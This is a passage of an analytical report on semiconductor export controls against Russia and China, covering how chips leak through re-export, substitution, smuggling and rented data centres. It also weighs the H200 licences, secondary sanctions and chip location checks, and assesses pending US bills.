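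The damage to the rest of the Russian economy is harder to weigh. Egorov and colleagues measured losses at firms that import many kinds of industrial goods, while the supply of weapons parts held up. Dropping the controls on goods with little military use would be reasonable if the only aim were to disarm Russia, but keeping them makes sense if the aim is also to shrink the economy that pays for the war.

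### Lost sales and slow enforcement

Controls impose costs on the firms that obey them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists compliance costs and the risk of losing the market to foreign competitors, especially where allies' rules are looser than US rules. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-off when the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

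This complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that the goods arrive anyway. When a trader re-exports a Texas Instruments chip or smuggles an Nvidia server, the manufacturer has already made its sale, so a control that leaks through resellers costs coalition firms little. They lose revenue only if buyers go without or switch to another maker, so a control that costs them a great deal must be having at least one of those effects.

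Chip firms also have more to lose from controls on China than from those on Russia, because the Chinese market is much larger. Before the war, exporters reported chip sales to Russia of $80–100 million a month, or about $1 billion a year. The world market was then worth more than $500 billion, so coalition firms had little to lose. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion.

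Another argument for dropping the controls is that enforcers cannot keep up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to growing grey markets in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and to developers who get more out of each chip through better algorithms. Better algorithms weaken a control because the target needs less hardware for the same result. But developers with more chips can use the same algorithms, so these alone do not close the gap between them and the target.

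Even Chatham House proposes adding limits on cloud access and on the use of advanced models rather than repealing the controls. American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from CoCom, whose controls delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. This is a reason not to expect controls to work for ever, but a government that wants only a few years' lead could accept the leaks.

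### Do bans build up the rival industry?

Huang argues that if Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, they will write their software for Nvidia and spend less on Chinese rivals, whereas a ban sends their money and engineers to Huawei. In remarks to Congress in December 2026, he accepted some limits for national security but opposed a ban on all sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, made the same case in 2025 for selling the H20, according to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025).

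The best evidence for this is Huawei's history. The United States cut the company off from American technology in 2019. Four years later, Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm processor made in China by SMIC. Brookings describes that as a recovery prompted by the ban. The timing fits that account, but it cannot show what Huawei would have done if it had kept its foreign suppliers.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that dropping the controls would not stop China from building its own chip industry. In a January 2026 blog post, he wrote that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another", and that American chips would only help them in the meantime. Brookings, which opposes tighter controls, describes a precedent that supports him. In the early 2000s, China refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments, although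 their networks were better, because it wanted its own company, UnionPay, to grow. No foreign government had barred Visa from operating there. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in China in 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in June 2026.

Huang and Amodei therefore disagree about what would replace the sales that Chinese chipmakers lost to Nvidia. If those chipmakers depend on ordinary customers, Nvidia can deprive them of revenue by competing. If the state will fund them and order companies to buy from them, Nvidia's presence makes less difference. Either way, they still have to be able to make the chips. Huawei's output for 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and its dependence on foreign memory and chipmaking machines limits it more than any lack of customers.

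Secretary of State Marco Rubio's position follows from that last point. In June 2026 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American lead. Those controls limit the chips a rival can make, while Huang's proposal would give it less reason to make its own. A government could therefore consistently allow sales of finished chips while blocking sales of the machines.

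The controls have not produced a significant domestic rival in Russia, where plants remain decades behind. But the controls have given Chinese makers of converters, antennas and drone modules a customer that used to buy from Europe. Russia is too small a market to explain the growth of China's chip industry.

### The H200 licences

The United States tried relaxing its controls in 2026. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. A rule published in January told officials to review each licence application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips across 21 applications, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had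 asked to sell more than 3.4 million, so officials approved about a quarter.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent on the usual measure, so the approved chips would have matched Huawei's expected output for 2026.

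Few of them arrived. By mid-May Chinese companies had not bought a single H200, Brookings reported, because Beijing would not let them. It concluded in June that American companies had "exactly zero market share" in Chinese AI chips and no prospect of recovery. That was premature. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200, to China in its fiscal third quarter, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. If each chip cost about $30,000, an assumed price, that was

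$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

or about 9% of the number approved. At an annual rate it was $9.6 billion, roughly a fifth of Huang's $50 billion market.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, although it still had licences. Huang had just resigned over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips, and Nvidia reinstated him within days at Trump's urging. Because the halt came during that scandal, it is not evidence about Chinese demand.

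China's Commerce Ministry publicly objects to American controls, and it said the November rule on rented computers undermined market rules and disrupted supply chains. But Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200s. The two positions are consistent if Beijing wants access to American chips without relying on them. Brookings suggests four motives: building up Chinese chipmakers, distrust of American promises, confidence in workarounds, and a belief that wide use of AI matters more than having the best model.

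Chinese buyers had good reason to distrust Washington after it reversed itself twice on the H20 in 2025. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that the United States eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. A buyer who expects that will not base a ten-year plan on Nvidia chips, however good they are.

The episode supports the part of Huang's argument that says chip sales to China hold back Huawei. If they did not, Beijing would have had less reason to restrict them. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, argues that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of domestic chips and weaken the incentive to adapt software to them. But the restrictions are also a problem for the policy Huang favours, because Beijing can limit purchases to avoid becoming dependent on American chips, and Washington cannot make it buy more.

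The trial was also too short and too small to show what steady sales would do. Software habits form over years, but Nvidia's deliveries seem to have lasted a few months. Some dependence already exists. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, told Global Times that domestic chips can do much of the work of running trained models. Training the next flagship models is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months.

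American officials interpreted the episode differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had argued in 2025 that even the H20 was too useful to sell because China could not make such chips at scale. Todd Young, a Republican senator, found both arguments persuasive and wanted technical limits that regulators would revise over time, instead of chip-by-chip decisions.

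Most participants in this debate have something to gain. Nvidia would profit from the sales. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose models cost about a sixth as much to use by some estimates, and it would benefit if they had fewer chips. In 2025 the US government arranged to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese sales in exchange for licences, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Semafor, and it later put a 25% tariff on the H200. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, which designs its own AI chips. Huang's and Amodei's predictions both suit their companies, though none of these interests makes an argument wrong.

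### Strong and weak cases for decontrol

The case for dropping a control is strongest when many firms outside the coalition make an equally good product and the sanctioned buyer pays no premium for it, because the control then changes only who makes the sale. The US Department of Commerce (1999) reasoned this way when it eased its limits on mass-market processors because they were too portable and widespread to control. It kept the limits on high-performance processors that sold in small quantities.

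The same questions give different answers for the goods in the two main cases:

| Good and buyer | Other makers | Quality of the alternative | Sign of pressure on the buyer | Case for dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static converters, Russia | Many in China, which supplied 95% of imports in 2025 | Probably adequate, though customs codes hide the grade | Unclear | Fairly strong |
| Standard microcontrollers, Russia | Several in China | Close, but new chips often need new software | Roughly double the pre-war price for chips | Mixed |
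| Computer-controlled machine tools, Russia | China, with few others | Uncertain | Premium near 300% on Chinese machines | Weak |
| AI chips, China | Mainly Huawei, with limited output | Weaker software and scarce memory | Developers smuggle or rent Nvidia chips | Weak |

Microcontrollers are the hardest case to decide. A Russian engineer could replace STMicroelectronics' STM32 with a Chinese chip, and probably would in many new designs. But Russian drones still carry the STM32 four years into the war, which suggests the substitute is not yet perfect. The case for keeping this control will weaken as Chinese makers copy more of these chips and engineers rewrite more of the software.

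The legal test in Part 768 fits AI chips poorly because it defines sufficient quantity by military need, while the American controls aim to limit the total computing power behind China's leading models. A military that wanted 10,000 AI chips could get them from less than 1% of Huawei's output, so by the legal measure China might already have enough. But Chinese factories cannot meet the leading models' demand for computing power. The quality criterion is also an obstacle to a finding of foreign availability, since Huawei's chips do not match Nvidia's performance.

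### Lifting the controls in a peace deal

A government might also drop controls that work, in return for something it wants more. The 28-point peace plan that the Trump administration circulated in November 2025 provided for lifting sanctions on Russia in stages, case by case. It also named artificial intelligence and data centres among the fields for long-term cooperation between the United States and Russia. On this view, the controls are worth trading because they impose extra costs on Russia.

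The difficulty is that ordinary chips are cheap to stockpile. Russia launched more than 32,000 Geran drones in 2025. If each had 112 foreign parts, the lower of the two counts for that year's Geran-2, and each part cost $8, about what traders declared for STM32-type chips, a year's supply would cost

32,000 × 112 × $8 = $29 million

With the higher count of 294 parts, the bill would be about $75 million. Russia seems to have stockpiled chips before the invasion, when its chip imports from the Netherlands tripled in December 2021. If the coalition lifted its controls for a few months and restored them after a broken ceasefire, Russian plants could already have bought several years' worth of drone parts at normal prices.

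AI chips are harder to hoard because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and newer ones soon outperform them. Chen estimates that the H20s and H200s already in China would sustain Chinese companies' current operations for only six to 12 months, so Washington could expect to see an effect within about a year of restoring the control on those chips.

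## Proposals to redesign the controls, matched to the routes

The original controls mainly bind exporters who ship goods out of the coalition, but the company that sends a chip to Russia or rents one to a Chinese firm usually comes later in the supply chain. The main redesigns therefore put the burden on the trader's bank, the chip's manufacturer, the makers of chipmaking machines or the operator of a data centre.

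### Re-export: penalties on traders and banks

A company in Hong Kong that resells chips to Russia earns a margin on each sale. Secondary sanctions could cost it its bank account, suppliers or access to dollars. It then has to charge more to cover the risk, or give up the trade if Russian buyers will not pay enough.

*The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) uses a model of world trade to study how much such threats can achieve. It starts from trade reports for the first two years of the war, which show that extra sales by China, Turkey, Kazakhstan, India and Brazil made up for about 45% of the fall in the coalition's technology exports to Russia, and for nearly 70% of the fall in CHP goods.

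The model has three regions: the coalition, Russia and the rest of the world. Firms differ in productivity, and only the most productive earn enough to export. When the coalition bans some exports, Russian buyers can turn to makers in the rest of the world, invest in domestic production, or buy the banned goods from shell companies that resell them unchanged. The model treats secondary sanctions as an extra cost for those resellers.

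Funke and Wende first compared two bans without secondary sanctions: a narrow one covering the 19.1% of product types that both the EU and the United States restrict, and a broad one covering the 44% that at least one of them restricts.

| Long-run result | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|
| Banned varieties that resellers re-export to Russia | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Russian GDP | −0.609% | −1.491% |
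| Coalition GDP | −0.013% | −0.032% |
| GDP of the rest of the world | +0.018% | +0.048% |

A broader ban leaks more because it makes reselling more attractive. But it does not backfire, since Russia's loss grows 2.4 times while the ban grows 2.3 times. If varieties are spread evenly across product types, the share that is banned and not resold also rises:

19.1% × (1 − 0.677) = 6.2%

44% × (1 − 0.762) = 10.5%

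So the higher rate of evasion is a reason to add secondary sanctions, not to keep the ban narrow.

Two kinds of secondary sanctions have different effects in the model, even when they raise resellers' costs by the same average amount. When the cost rises equally for all goods, the least productive resellers leave the market, but the average price of re-exported goods barely changes. When the cost rises most for high-technology goods, the average price goes up, Russia buys less of each good, and reselling becomes less profitable. In the model, targeting traders in advanced goods therefore works better than spreading the same effort across all listed goods.

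Funke and Wende overstate their result when they write in the full paper's abstract that targeted secondary bans "have proven an impactful policy tool". They simulated the bans and did not measure how much real threats raise a trader's costs. Their model also leaves out retaliation by Beijing. In a version where buyers gradually find alternatives, the damage to Russia is largest at the start and then shrinks.

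The American order of December 2023 against foreign banks, the best-known real threat, did not immediately raise the premium that Russia pays China. According to Risinger and Hilgenstock, the premium had already doubled earlier in 2023, as Chinese deliveries grew.

This may not contradict the model. A threat to banks raises the cost of paying for any military good, so it resembles the equal increase that leaves average prices almost unchanged in the simulation. The premium also covers goods that China makes itself, whereas the model's secondary sanctions apply to re-exports. Quantities are a better test, and they provide stronger evidence that threats work. India's sales of components to Russia collapsed after the United States warned its banks, although other causes may have contributed.

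Another trade model may eventually give a better answer. *Escaping Protectionism*, by Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, uses Russian customs records to compare actual enforcement with two extremes, one with no re-exports and one with unhindered re-exports. The comparison separates what enforcement has achieved from what it could still achieve.

The threat also depends heavily on the United States. Hilgenstock (2025), in *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*, argues that these sanctions have been highly effective in third countries but that only the United States uses them aggressively. If the United States left the coalition, it would therefore leave a gap that Europe could not currently fill.

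The EU traditionally opposed secondary sanctions, as The Moscow Times noted in 2024, even though its own export figures suggested diversion. In January 2024, Armenia imported €6.5 million of maritime navigation equipment from the EU and Kyrgyzstan imported almost €1 million, although both countries are landlocked.

The EU has since changed its position. On 23 April 2026 it adopted its 20th package of sanctions, according to the law firm Ashurst (2026). *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists 16 new targets in China, the UAE, Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Belarus that had supplied Russia's arms industry with weapons systems or dual-use goods. The EU also imposed tighter export restrictions on 60 more organisations, some in China and Hong Kong. It banned exports of all computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan, the first time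 it had used its power to ban exports of a product to a whole country because of re-exports.

The 21st package followed in July. 24.hu's *Elfogadta az EU az Oroszország elleni 21. szankciós csomagot* (2026) reports that the EU sanctioned 37 people and companies for their part in making or supplying long-range drones. The EU also tightened export limits on 51 organisations, including Chinese, Hong Kong, Indian and Turkish firms. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions as largest listings package targets crypto, banks*, the package barred transactions with a Kyrgyz bank and three other banks outside Russia.

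Export limits of this kind restrict what EU companies may sell to a listed trader. They have little effect on a Shenzhen firm that buys Malaysian-packaged chips from a Chinese wholesaler and pays in yuan. Traders would find it harder to avoid the Kyrgyz ban by founding a new company, but they can move to a neighbouring country, as they have done before, and the ban also affects legitimate Kyrgyz workshops. The ban covers only a small part of Russia's supply of machine tools, most of which now comes from China.

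Sanctions on third-country companies can also provoke retaliation. After the EU sanctioned two small Chinese banks in July 2025, China barred two Lithuanian banks from dealing with Chinese organisations. *Dealing with Third-Country Involvement in Sanctions Evasion* (2025), by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, describes the legal, geopolitical and economic trade-offs of the EU's growing use of rules that reach beyond its borders.

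### Relocated production: duties on the manufacturer

Chips made and sold in Asia never pass through EU customs, so EU law places duties on European companies instead. Since March 2024, exporters of CHP items and certain other goods have had to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most third countries. The contract must provide a remedy if the buyer breaks the ban, and the exporter must report any breach to its national authority. Since December 2024, sellers of CHP items have also had to assess the risk that their goods will reach Russia and ensure that the companies they control abroad do the same.

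The clause costs manufacturers little and gives them a reason to drop a distributor, but it binds only the first buyer. The EU's separate "best efforts" duty covers subsidiaries, but what the parent company must do depends on how much control it actually has. A company that shares ownership of a plant with a Chinese partner, as STMicroelectronics does in Shenzhen, could argue that its control is limited.

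Regulators must also show that the goods are genuine. According to FREE Network's *Torbjörn Becker on Sanctions Evasion Through Third Countries* (2025), the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet found that Russian drones contained bearings marked with the brand of SKF, a Swedish manufacturer, and traced to its Chinese factory. SKF says they are counterfeits. An analysis of Russian customs data by the research firm Corisk suggests that SKF-labelled products worth up to half a billion kronor (roughly $50 million) may have entered Russia indirectly. Customs records that label goods as SKF products don't show whether SKF made them, so a regulator would need the factory's production and sales files.

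Large fines have mostly followed sales the company made itself. In April 2023 the American authorities fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for supplying Huawei without a licence. Seagate had made many of the drives abroad, but the foreign direct product rule covered them, so the case shows that American law can punish sales of goods made abroad. However, Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei. In January 2025 the Californian machine-tool maker Haas Automation agreed to pay about $2.5 million, a small sum for a large manufacturer, partly over parts that had reached sanctioned Russian companies.

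Private lawsuits could put more pressure on companies. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics in a Texas state court over Russian missile and drone attacks. They argue that the companies ignored clear signs that resellers were sending their chips to Russia. To win, the plaintiffs will probably have to connect a company's negligence to the weapons that injured them, but a chip's path is rarely documented that far.

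In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers, which accused them of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The Court based its ruling on a law that protects the gun industry but not chipmakers. Still, like plaintiffs suing chipmakers, Mexico had tried to hold manufacturers responsible for crimes committed several sales later. Even a losing suit against chipmakers might force them to disclose what they knew about their distributors.

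Duties on manufacturers work better when the manufacturer has to know its customer. A plant that makes an advanced chip gets the design from the company that ordered it. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip plants and packaging firms new duties to check these customers, and the November 2026 rule tightened those duties. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), plants now have to check separately where a designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. If either is in China or another restricted country, the designer generally needs American approval.

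This would have made it harder for Huawei to order wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, though a front company with a false owner could still have got through. It would not easily work for ordinary microcontrollers, which the manufacturer designs itself and sells to many customers. The disappearance of NXP's chips from Russian drones is the best sign that pressure on a single manufacturer can work, though Russia found other suppliers.

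### Substitution: controls on machines and memory

When Russia buys a Chinese chip, no coalition firm makes the sale, but the coalition can still restrict what the Chinese chipmaker needs, especially manufacturing equipment. This works only where the coalition still makes inputs that China cannot.

The US government has been moving in this direction for years. A December 2024 rule added eight entries to the American control list and revised eight others, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). These entries cover high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. The rule also extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad. The evidence for upstream controls is strongest for memory, because a memory shortage now holds back Huawei's AI chips more than a processor shortage does.

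The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would go further on machines by compelling American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Under the latest text, described in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, officials would first negotiate with the allies and then impose American controls on foreign companies. Companies such as ASML could service the restricted machines that Chinese plants already have if they got American permission, whereas an earlier text would have banned such servicing.

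The servicing provision matters because an export ban stops only new machines. Installed ones keep running, so the ban takes years to affect chip output. Machines that print circuits need regular maintenance, and refusing to service them could affect production much sooner. Licensing keeps that option open but lets future administrations decide whether to use it.

The costs fall largely on allies. Eastland reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. If American pressure ends those sales, the Dutch government may be less willing to help with other controls. Chinese toolmakers would also gain customers, the same objection Jensen Huang makes to chip bans. The counter-argument is that machines are harder to copy than chips, so Chinese customers would take longer to find a substitute.

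These measures come late for the chips in Russian drones. China already has a large share of the world's capacity for ordinary chips, and its plants can keep making microcontrollers on the machines they have. Coalition controls can keep Chinese machine tools expensive for Russia, but they cannot stop Chinese companies from selling them.

Governments could also bargain with Beijing. Washington did so when it gave up a tool against re-export, at least for a year, to secure minerals for its own industry. In September 2025 the United States extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, which would have made it harder for a listed trader to carry on through a subsidiary. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then suspended this affiliates rule. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates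 Rule Expansion* reports that the suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and that China was to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

A Dutch dispute from the same weeks shows how Beijing can also use chip packaging as leverage. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that go into almost every car. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so Nexperia also risked restrictions under the affiliates rule. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. It feared that the company's Chinese chief executive would move technology and production out of Europe, and an Amsterdam court soon suspended him.

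On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but packages about 70% of its products in China. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China began allowing some exports again in November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

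The Netherlands had legal authority over the company and Europe had most of the wafers, but China had the packaging plants and could cut off the finished parts within days. Replacing those plants would take much longer than a car factory's stocks of parts would last. Any European government that tried to cut off wafers to Chinese packaging plants, including the one STMicroelectronics runs in Shenzhen, would face the same risk. Moving packaging to Malaysia or the Philippines would reduce that risk, but coalition firms would have to pay for the plants before they needed them.

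### Smuggled AI chips: checks on location

A smuggled AI chip ends up in a different country from the one on its export papers, so one remedy is to ask the chip where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on delay. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time until the reply arrives sets a limit on the distance:

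maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 thousandths of a second, the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 km

away, which fits a data centre in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not reply in less than 26 thousandths of a second. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. To fake the reply from another machine, the smuggler would need the secret key inside the chip.

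Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. It cannot determine a chip's exact location, and it works best with many trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. A chip that never connects to the internet would not reply, but an unexplained failure to reply would be a reason to inspect the site.

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks but leaves the method open. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chip as options. Signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, also found them the cheapest. If officials accepted sworn statements alone, the requirement would add little, since smugglers already lie on export papers.

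The chip industry mainly objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could comply. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

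Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. According to Eastland, the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can report processors' locations for American government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although software that a customer runs may be easier to defeat than a check built into the chip.

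Infobae notes that the bill provides no way to disable a diverted chip, so American officials would have to act on the location information. They were slow to do so with Megaspeed. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before it could run. That would make smuggling much less useful, but it would also let Washington, or a hacker who stole its keys, switch off data centres around the world. Foreign buyers would have a good reason to prefer chips without such a lock.

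### Rented AI chips: the remote-access rule

A location check would not catch a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from evading the controls through data centres in third countries. Whether the rule applies depends on computing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

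A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) translates this into hardware. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s

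or 334 of the newer B200s. The limit is less than a thousandth of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent in large clusters abroad. Digitally linked sites count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one customer's chips between buildings.

The rule requires chip suppliers to obtain a data centre's records of who rents its computers and who owns those tenants. If the data centre cannot or will not supply them, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier first resolves the doubt. This addresses a recurring weakness in the Russian controls, which let a seller avoid liability by not asking. Checking a few hundred data centres is also far easier than checking every buyer of microcontrollers.

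Data centres that already serve such tenants on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that do not get one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American officials cannot easily remove chips from a building in Johor, so the practical penalty is losing access to the next generation. An operator with one dominant Chinese tenant might accept that penalty for a while, but its chips would soon fall behind.

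The same rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The requirement is aimed at smuggling as well as renting. It also places five trading partners under suspicion and favours American cloud companies there, which US officials may welcome but Malaysian officials may resent.

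According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), no licence is needed when a data centre provides computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that picks the videos a social media user sees. This exception could matter a great deal because ByteDance, the probable main tenant in Johor, runs this kind of system. It does not cover anything that generates new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, so BIS would have to verify what the tenant runs on them, and the rule provides no inspectors in Malaysia.

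The rule also leaves out computers inside the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore still try to rent American chips there, where the US government at least has the power to inspect them. The embargoed countries include Russia, so the limit would also apply if Sberbank rented large numbers of American chips in a third country.

The most serious objection is legal. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this authority. The House passed the bill (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but it has not become law. A court could treat BIS's support for the bill as evidence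 that it lacked the authority.

BIS also says that some rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, under an older ban on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls such claims significant but contestable. BIS (2026) had made clear in guidance published on 31 May that advanced AI chips for a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary needed a licence, but a Malaysian operator that owns the chips and rents them out is a different case. BIS's position may scare operators into cutting ties with Chinese tenants, or prompt them to sue.

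### The bills in Congress

Three bills would put several of these redesigns into law. As of 5 December 2026 none had passed, but all were close. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, though the White House can still press for changes.

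The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It would require location or inventory checks and oblige chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion. The Match Act deals with chipmaking machines.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Its provisions on remote access could strengthen the legal basis of the November rule. An earlier version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced by 42 votes to 2 in January, would have let Congress stop individual licences by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it because it would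 limit the President's freedom to bargain with China. His objection has some merit, since the suspension of the affiliates rule was such a bargain. But Chinese companies have less reason to believe a control will last if a president can trade it away at any time.

None of the three bills would do much about ordinary chips in Russian weapons. Their sponsors designed them for goods that few companies make and that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

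| Route | Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-export | Secondary sanctions on traders and banks | Indian sales collapsed after an American warning; simulations favour targeting advanced goods | No immediate rise in China's prices to Russia; depends on the United States; new traders replace old ones |
| Re-export through one country | Ban on exporting a product to that country, as with Kyrgyzstan | No measured result yet | Traders can move next door; honest buyers suffer |
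| Relocated production | Contract clauses, duties for subsidiaries, fines and lawsuits | NXP parts almost vanished from Russian drones | Hard to prove what a manufacturer knew; Russia can change brands |
| Substitution | Controls on machines and memory | Scarce memory limits Huawei's output | Too late for most ordinary chips; China can retaliate, as with Nexperia |
| Smuggled AI chips | Location checks | Demonstrations on the H100; Nvidia now requires tracking software for some customers | Finds diverted chips but cannot switch them off |
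| Rented AI chips | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Too new to measure, but the limit is low enough to cover the large clusters | Doubtful legal authority; exception for recommender systems |
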